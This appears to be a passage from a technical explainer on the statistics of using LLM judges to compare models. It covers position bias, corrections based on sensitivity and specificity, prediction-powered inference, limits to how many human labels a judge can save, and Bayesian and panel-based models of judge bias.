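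JudgeLM was trained on answers from 2023 models, and the age of its training data may explain part of its poor result on JudgeBiasBench. Its own test uses answers from the same models, so it can't show whether JudgeLM does worse on answers from newer ones.

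## Using a biased judge to compare models

Most people who use a judge want to know which of two models is better. They collect both models' answers to the same questions, have the judge compare each pair, and report model A's win rate, which is the share of pairs that A wins, usually counting each tie as half a win.

Random error in the win rate comes from the choice of questions, and it shrinks as their number n grows:

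standard error = √(win rate × (1 − win rate) ÷ n)

For a win rate near 50 percent, the standard error is about 0.7 percentage points with 5,000 pairs and 0.35 with 20,000. Adding pairs doesn't reduce the judge's bias, because the judge is on average as biased on new pairs as on earlier ones, so the confidence interval narrows around the wrong win rate.

### The effect of a fixed order

The position figures for JudgeLM show how large this bias can be. Suppose models A and B are equally good, the judge never declares a tie, and any verdict that changes with the order of the answers switches from one model to the other. The weakest judge (7B, 3,500 examples) is consistent on 73.45 percent of pairs, so each model wins half of those, or 36.7 percent of all pairs. A also wins the 19.83 percent of pairs on which the judge favors the first answer if A always comes first, or the 6.72 percent on which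 it favors the second if A always comes second.

| Judge | A's win rate, A always first | A's win rate, B always first | Average | Shift from the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, 3,500 examples | 56.6 | 43.4 | 50.0 | 6.6 |
| 33B, 100,000 examples | 50.8 | 49.2 | 50.0 | 0.8 |

The gap in win rate between the two orders equals the net position bias, so showing the answers in a fixed order shifts the win rate by half that bias. With 5,000 pairs, the weakest judge's 95 percent confidence interval would run from 55.2 to 57.9 percent, and a user would confidently conclude that A is better. The strongest judge's interval would run from 49.4 to 52.2 percent, which includes the true win rate. The shift from position bias exceeds one standard error after about 60 pairs for the weakest judge and about 3,800 for the strongest.

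The calculation assumes that every change is a full reversal, but Zhu and colleagues also count changes from a win to a tie, which move the win rate only half as far. They don't report how many changes were of this kind, so the weakest judge's shift could be anywhere from 1.6 to 8.2 points. The strongest judge's shift could be anywhere from 2.1 points in favor of the first position to 0.9 points in favor of the second.

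### Averaging over both orders

Judging each pair in both orders and averaging the results cancels the shift, because each model comes first equally often. Choosing a random order for each pair also cancels it on average, and needs only one run per pair. Random order is more precise for the same amount of computation if the user has enough questions. With the weakest judge and two equal models, 10,000 runs give a standard error of 0.5 points when they cover 10,000 pairs in random order, and 0.6 points when they cover 5,000 pairs in both orders. However, only judging pairs in both orders shows how many verdicts depend on order.

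Neither design recovers the judge's preference on the unstable pairs. Suppose A is better on 60 percent of both the stable and the unstable pairs, and the judge gets every stable pair right. Each unstable pair counts as half a win for each model, so A's measured win rate is 57.3 percent with the weakest judge and 58.8 percent with the strongest. A still leads, but by less than it should. Dropping the unstable pairs would restore the 60 percent here, but only because A has the same advantage on both kinds of pair. In practice, the unstable pairs are often the ones where the two answers are closest in quality.

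Soumik's rule is to declare a tie whenever the two verdicts differ. This gives the same win rate as averaging if every change is a full reversal and a tie counts as half a win. The two rules differ when one order produces a win and the other a tie. With a judge that gives scores, such as JudgeLM, a third option is to average A's lead over the two orders. In the earlier arithmetic, this cancels b, the bonus for coming first, and leaves d, the difference in content.

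| A's lead when first | A's lead when second | Average of the verdicts | Tie if they differ | Average of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | +1 | A wins | A wins | A wins by 2 |
| +2 | 0 | three-quarters of a win for A | tie | A wins by 1 |
| +3 | −1 | half a win each | tie | A wins by 1 |
| +2 | −2 | half a win each | tie | tie |

Averaging each answer's scores across both orders keeps the most information, but it removes position bias only if the judge adds the same number of points to whichever answer comes first. For example, if an answer would get 10 out of 10 in either position, the judge can't give it extra points for coming first.

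None of these rules helps with errors that don't depend on order, such as those caused by false beliefs or a preference for bullet points.

### Correcting for known error rates

Human labels can correct for some of those errors. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a formula that statisticians developed for imperfect screening tests. It applies when a judge marks single answers as correct or incorrect, and it uses two properties of the judge. Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the judge marks as correct, and specificity is the share of incorrect answers that it marks as incorrect. The measured rate then mixes true and false acceptances:

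measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Lee and colleagues give the example of a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. It gives a model that is right 50 percent of the time a score of 60 percent, and a model that is right 90 percent of the time a score of 84 percent. The judge overestimates a model's accuracy when the true rate is below 75 percent and underestimates it when the true rate is higher. The 40-point gap between these two models shrinks to 24 points, because the judge multiplies every gap by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.6 here. The ranking stays correct as long as both error rates are the same for every model.

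The same formula works for comparisons without ties if "correct" means that A's answer is better. Sensitivity is then the share of A's deserved wins that the judge awards to A, and specificity is the corresponding share for B.

Users have to estimate the two rates from answers that both people and the judge have marked, which adds uncertainty:

variance = [ p(1 − p) ÷ n + (1 − t)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) ÷ m₀ + t² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ m₁ ] ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

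Here p is the measured rate on n test answers, t is the corrected rate, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of incorrect and correct answers with human labels. Suppose a judge passes 60 percent of 5,000 answers, and its estimated sensitivity is 0.90 and specificity 0.80, based on 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers labeled by humans. The corrected rate is 57 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 7 points either way, which would barely narrow even with unlimited test answers.

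Two hundred human labels on a random sample of the model's answers would give an equally wide interval without a judge, so this judge saves no labelling when evaluating a single model. If its sensitivity and specificity were both 0.95, the interval would narrow to about 3.4 points either way with unlimited test answers. Lee and colleagues also find that the method beats human labels alone only for some combinations of error rates and true rate. They narrow the interval further by first labelling a pilot set of about ten correct and ten incorrect answers, then deciding how to divide the remaining labels between the two kinds.

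### Error rates that differ between models

Measuring the judge's error rates once and using them for every model saves labels, but it fails if those error rates differ between models. Suppose two models both get a measured rate of 60 percent, and the judge's specificity is 0.80 for both. If its sensitivity is 0.90 on the first model's answers and 0.80 on the second's, the models' true rates are 57 percent and 67 percent, respectively.

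There is good reason to expect such differences, because a fine-tuned judge may miss the subtler mistakes of models newer than its training data, which would lower its specificity for those models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends that anyone who applies the same error rates to different models justify doing so. They should report sensitivity + specificity − 1 for each model and treat a clear difference as a strong warning against using shared rates.

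That difference can miss the effect of style bias. A judge that likes one model's formatting will probably accept more of its right answers and more of its wrong ones, so sensitivity rises as specificity falls. For example, a judge might have a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 on a well-formatted model, and 0.8 for both on a plain one. The sum is 1.6 in both cases, but if the judge accepts 60 percent of each model's answers, the true share of right answers is 50 percent for the first model and 67 percent for the second. Users therefore need to compare sensitivity and specificity separately, and the paper asks them to report both.

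Checking whether a judge is equally sensitive for two models takes many answers known to be correct. With 100 correct answers from each model, the difference between sensitivities of 0.90 and 0.80 has a standard error of 5 points, so even a gap that large would be barely distinguishable from chance. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* warns that a modest remaining bias can reverse the apparent winner when two models are nearly tied. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* partly addresses the problem with a version of its estimator that allows different error rates for different groups of answers. This helps if the user can identify the groups on which the judge does worse.

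Another approach, which needs no human labels, is to estimate statistically how much the judge rewards a feature such as length, then subtract that effect. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested this for picking the best few answers from several. It helped on LLMBar, where the superficially attractive answer is wrong. It made results worse on SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries with human quality scores, because people also preferred the longer summaries (a correlation of 0.79). On Nectar, which has seven answers per question and rankings by GPT-4, the share of the top two answers that the method found fell from 58 to 52 percent. Unlabeled data can't show whether length is a bias or a sign of quality, so a user needs at least some trusted labels before subtracting its effect.

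### Combining many judge labels with a few human ones

Prediction-powered inference avoids separate error rates. The judge rates a large set of answers, people rate a small random sample, and the judge rates that sample too:

estimate = judge's average on the large set + average of (human score − judge's score) on the small set

If the judge passes 60 percent of a model's 10,000 answers, and on 200 others it passes 62 percent while people pass 58 percent, subtracting the 4-point difference gives an estimated pass rate of 56 percent. That difference measures the judge's average error on this model, whatever its cause, so the method corrects for both style bias and knowledge errors.

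The human sample must come from the same model and the same kind of question, or the estimate can be biased, as Lee and colleagues show. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, and the human labels come from an older test on which 80 percent of answers were correct. The judge's average on that test is 4 points too low. On a new test where only 40 percent of answers are correct, its average is 48 percent, which is 8 points too high. Prediction-powered inference would add 4 points and report 52 percent. The error-rate formula would return the correct 40 percent, because it depends only on sensitivity and specificity, which haven't changed.

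How many human labels can a judge save? Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, show that the answer depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's scores and the human ones. With unlimited judge labels and the best weighting of the two sources, each human label is worth

1 ÷ (1 − ρ²)

labels. They prove that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it rates, this can't exceed 2. A user who needs 1,000 human labels without a judge will still need at least 500 with one, however many answers the judge rates.

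A simple case shows why. Suppose a model answers 90 percent of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, and the judge marks it by comparing its answers with the judge's own. If the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the model's, the formula gives these values:

| Judge's accuracy on the questions | Value of 100 human labels |
|---|---|
| 85% | 135 |
| 90% | 164 |
| 95% | 253 |
| 99% | 973 |

When a judge and a model are equally accurate, a disagreement between them is as likely to result from the judge's error as from the model's, so it provides little information about the model. Large savings require a judge that is much more accurate than the model. In experiments on MT-Bench and on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, Dorner and colleagues found savings above a factor of two only when the strongest models of the time judged much weaker ones.

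This is a problem for anyone who wants a small fine-tuned judge to rate the newest models. But the limit applies to the accuracy of the judgments, and a judge with good reference answers may correctly mark answers to questions it couldn't answer itself.

Without human labels, a weak judge can even reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Model X gets the same 80 right and 5 more, and model Y gets the 80 and 15 more. The judge marks each extra correct answer wrong because it contradicts the judge's own answer, and it marks shared mistakes correct. It therefore gives X, the worse model, 95 percent and Y only 85. Dorner and colleagues produced such a reversal with GPT-4's labels and a series of fictitious models made by correcting some of Claude Sonnet's wrong answers. In a more realistic test, Llama 3 70B, which was 79 percent accurate itself, got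 the order of the ten best models on MMLU badly wrong.

A judge with high agreement can still rank models wrongly. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with 90 percent agreement can be off by up to 10 points in either direction on any model, so agreement alone guarantees the correct ranking only when models are more than 20 points apart. JudgeLM's headline figure of about 90 percent measures agreement with GPT-4. Twenty points is the worst case. A judge often makes similar errors on similar models, so a smaller gap may be enough, but a user can't assume this without checking.

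### Consistent judges and unstable rankings of judges

High reliability doesn't guarantee that a judge is unbiased either. In tests by Norman and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash, like Qwen3 8B, gave nearly identical verdicts on every rerun (a reliability of 0.988) despite its severe position bias. If a user always showed such a judge one model's answers first, every rerun would produce the same inflated win rate.

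The choice of judge also depends on the test. Norman and colleagues ranked 21 judges on MT-Bench, JudgeBench and RewardBench, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 were in the top three on all of them. Llama 3.3 70B came 5th on MT-Bench, which records human preferences, and 20th on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct. MiniMax M2.7 came 17th on MT-Bench and 5th on JudgeBench.

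They ranked the judges by Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

kappa = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Many of the changes in rank mean little, because only 3.5 points of kappa separate 5th place from 17th on MT-Bench. On JudgeBench, however, scores run from 0.27 to 0.88, and Llama's 0.28 is near the bottom. A good result on human preferences therefore doesn't show that a judge can recognize correct answers.

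Norman and colleagues also warn that 85 percent agreement on MT-Bench corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.48, and they attribute the gap to chance agreement. Chance can't explain all of it, because with the one-third chance agreement they assume, 85 percent would give a kappa of 0.78. Their agreement figure leaves out the pairs that people called ties, and their kappa probably includes them, which would account for much of the rest. Kappa is still worth reporting, but on the same pairs as the agreement figure.

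### Modeling each judge's bias

Instead of averaging a judge's bias away, a statistical model can estimate it. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, give each pair of answers a true preference θ and each judge a position bias β. The log-odds that the judge picks A over B are then:

A first: 2θ + 2β

B first: 2θ − 2β

Adding the two lines and dividing by 4 gives θ, and subtracting them and dividing by 4 gives β. If the judge sees the answers in only one order, no amount of data can separate the quality of the first answer from the judge's bias toward first answers. The statistical model also estimates how often each human rater confuses one verdict with another, and reports a probability for each outcome instead of a single winner.

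On 1,000 simulated comparisons, BayesJudge estimated a position bias (β) of 0.01 for an unbiased judge and 1.40 for a judge built to favor the first answer. A β of 1.40 means that the judge picks the first of two equally good answers about 16 times as often as the second. On real summaries, the model's uncertainty correlated moderately (0.40) with disagreement among eight human raters, so it could help users decide which pairs to send to people.

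In the same data, the result depends on whose labels are treated as correct. Zhang and colleagues hid one rater's labels at a time and predicted them from the remaining evidence. Adding GPT-4o-mini's verdicts raised accuracy from 43.7 to 65.3 percent for the three experts but lowered it from 68.9 to 42.3 percent for the five crowdworkers.

BayesJudge models only the judge's position bias, and it gives each judge a single β. A judge that favors the first position on some pairs and the second on others, as JudgeLM-33B seems to do on math questions, would get a β near zero.

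### Panels of judges

If judges have different weaknesses, combining several should give more accurate verdicts than using one. For example, if three judges are each right on 80 percent of pairs and their mistakes are independent, their majority verdict is right on 89.6 percent.

The simplest panel gives every judge an equal vote, even though some are much better than others. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, weight them instead. Each model i has a quality score s, each judge k has a sharpness γ, and

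P(judge k prefers model i to model j) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−γ(k) × (s(i) − s(j))))

If model i leads by 1 point, a judge with γ = 2 picks it 88 percent of the time, one with γ = 0.5 picks it 62 percent of the time, and one with γ = 0 picks at random. The method finds the scores and γ values that best fit all the verdicts, without human labels. A judge with γ near 0 has little influence on the ranking.

In simulations, Xu and colleagues compared their judge-aware model with a standard model that treats all judges as equal. The judge-aware model's 95 percent intervals contained the true score about 95 percent of the time. The standard model's intervals contained it less often, and adding data made this worse because the intervals shrank around biased estimates. The simulations favor the judge-aware model because the simulated verdicts followed its formula exactly. Xu and colleagues also report that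 their model brought rankings closer to human preferences on several public benchmarks.

Weighting can't detect a bias that the judges share. As Xu and colleagues point out, γ measures how sharply a judge follows the ranking that the model has learned, and that ranking needn't be correct. If most of a panel rewards long answers, the learned ranking will favor them too. A judge that ignores length will then look unreliable and get less weight.

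Suppose instead that the three judges in the example above are all wrong together on 10 percent of pairs and make independent mistakes on the rest, so that each is still right on 80 percent overall. The majority is then right on only 86.9 percent of pairs, and adding more judges of this kind could not raise that above 90 percent.

Judges seem likely to share some biases. Four of the five judges that Soumik tested strongly preferred Markdown, so a panel of those four would too. Judges trained on GPT-4's labels probably share some of its mistakes. Position bias is easier to offset with a panel, since GPT-4 tended to favor the second answer and JudgeLM the first, but a single judge can also offset it by judging each pair in both orders.

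Taking the majority vote from repeated runs of a single judge removes randomness but not bias, because the vote settles on the judge's usual verdict even when that verdict is wrong. Yagubyan found that a majority of 11 runs matched the majority of 50 runs 95 percent of the time on average, and that the hardest questions needed 15 runs. The two OpenAI judges in that experiment had the same majority verdict on only 76 percent of the 29 tasks, so the result can still depend on which judge the user chose, even after many runs.

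### Checks to run and report

Norman and colleagues propose that anyone testing a judge should at least report kappa next to raw agreement, run the judge in both orders, repeat each judgment at least three times, and use two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correctness. They add that a judge with a reliability above 0.95 should not be called reliable unless its position bias is also below 0.10 on their scale. That limit is loose, because a bias of 0.10 can move a win rate by 10 points if one model always comes first.

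Their list doesn't cover reference answers, layout or error rates that differ between models. The table adds checks for these.

| Problem | Check | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Position bias | Judge every pair in both orders | Consistency, both leans, and the win rate averaged over orders |
| Randomness | Repeat a sample of pairs without changing the order | Share of verdicts that change |
| Format bias | Keep to the judge's training prompt, and run a sample with and without reference answers | Agreement with human labels and consistency in each case |
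| Style bias | Compare answers with the same content in plain prose and in Markdown | Share of verdicts for each version |
| Knowledge errors | Have experts mark a random sample of the judged answers | Sensitivity and specificity, with the source of the labels |
| Error rates that differ between models | Label a separate sample for each model, including the newest | Both rates for each model, with confidence intervals |
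| Shared errors in a panel | Compare the judges' mistakes on labelled pairs | Share of pairs on which all the judges are wrong |

The first four checks need few or no human labels, so a small team can run them. The last three need human labels. With the judge in the earlier example, 200 labels per model would leave an uncertainty of about 7 points either way. If two models are closer than that, the user can report which the judge prefers, but not which is better.
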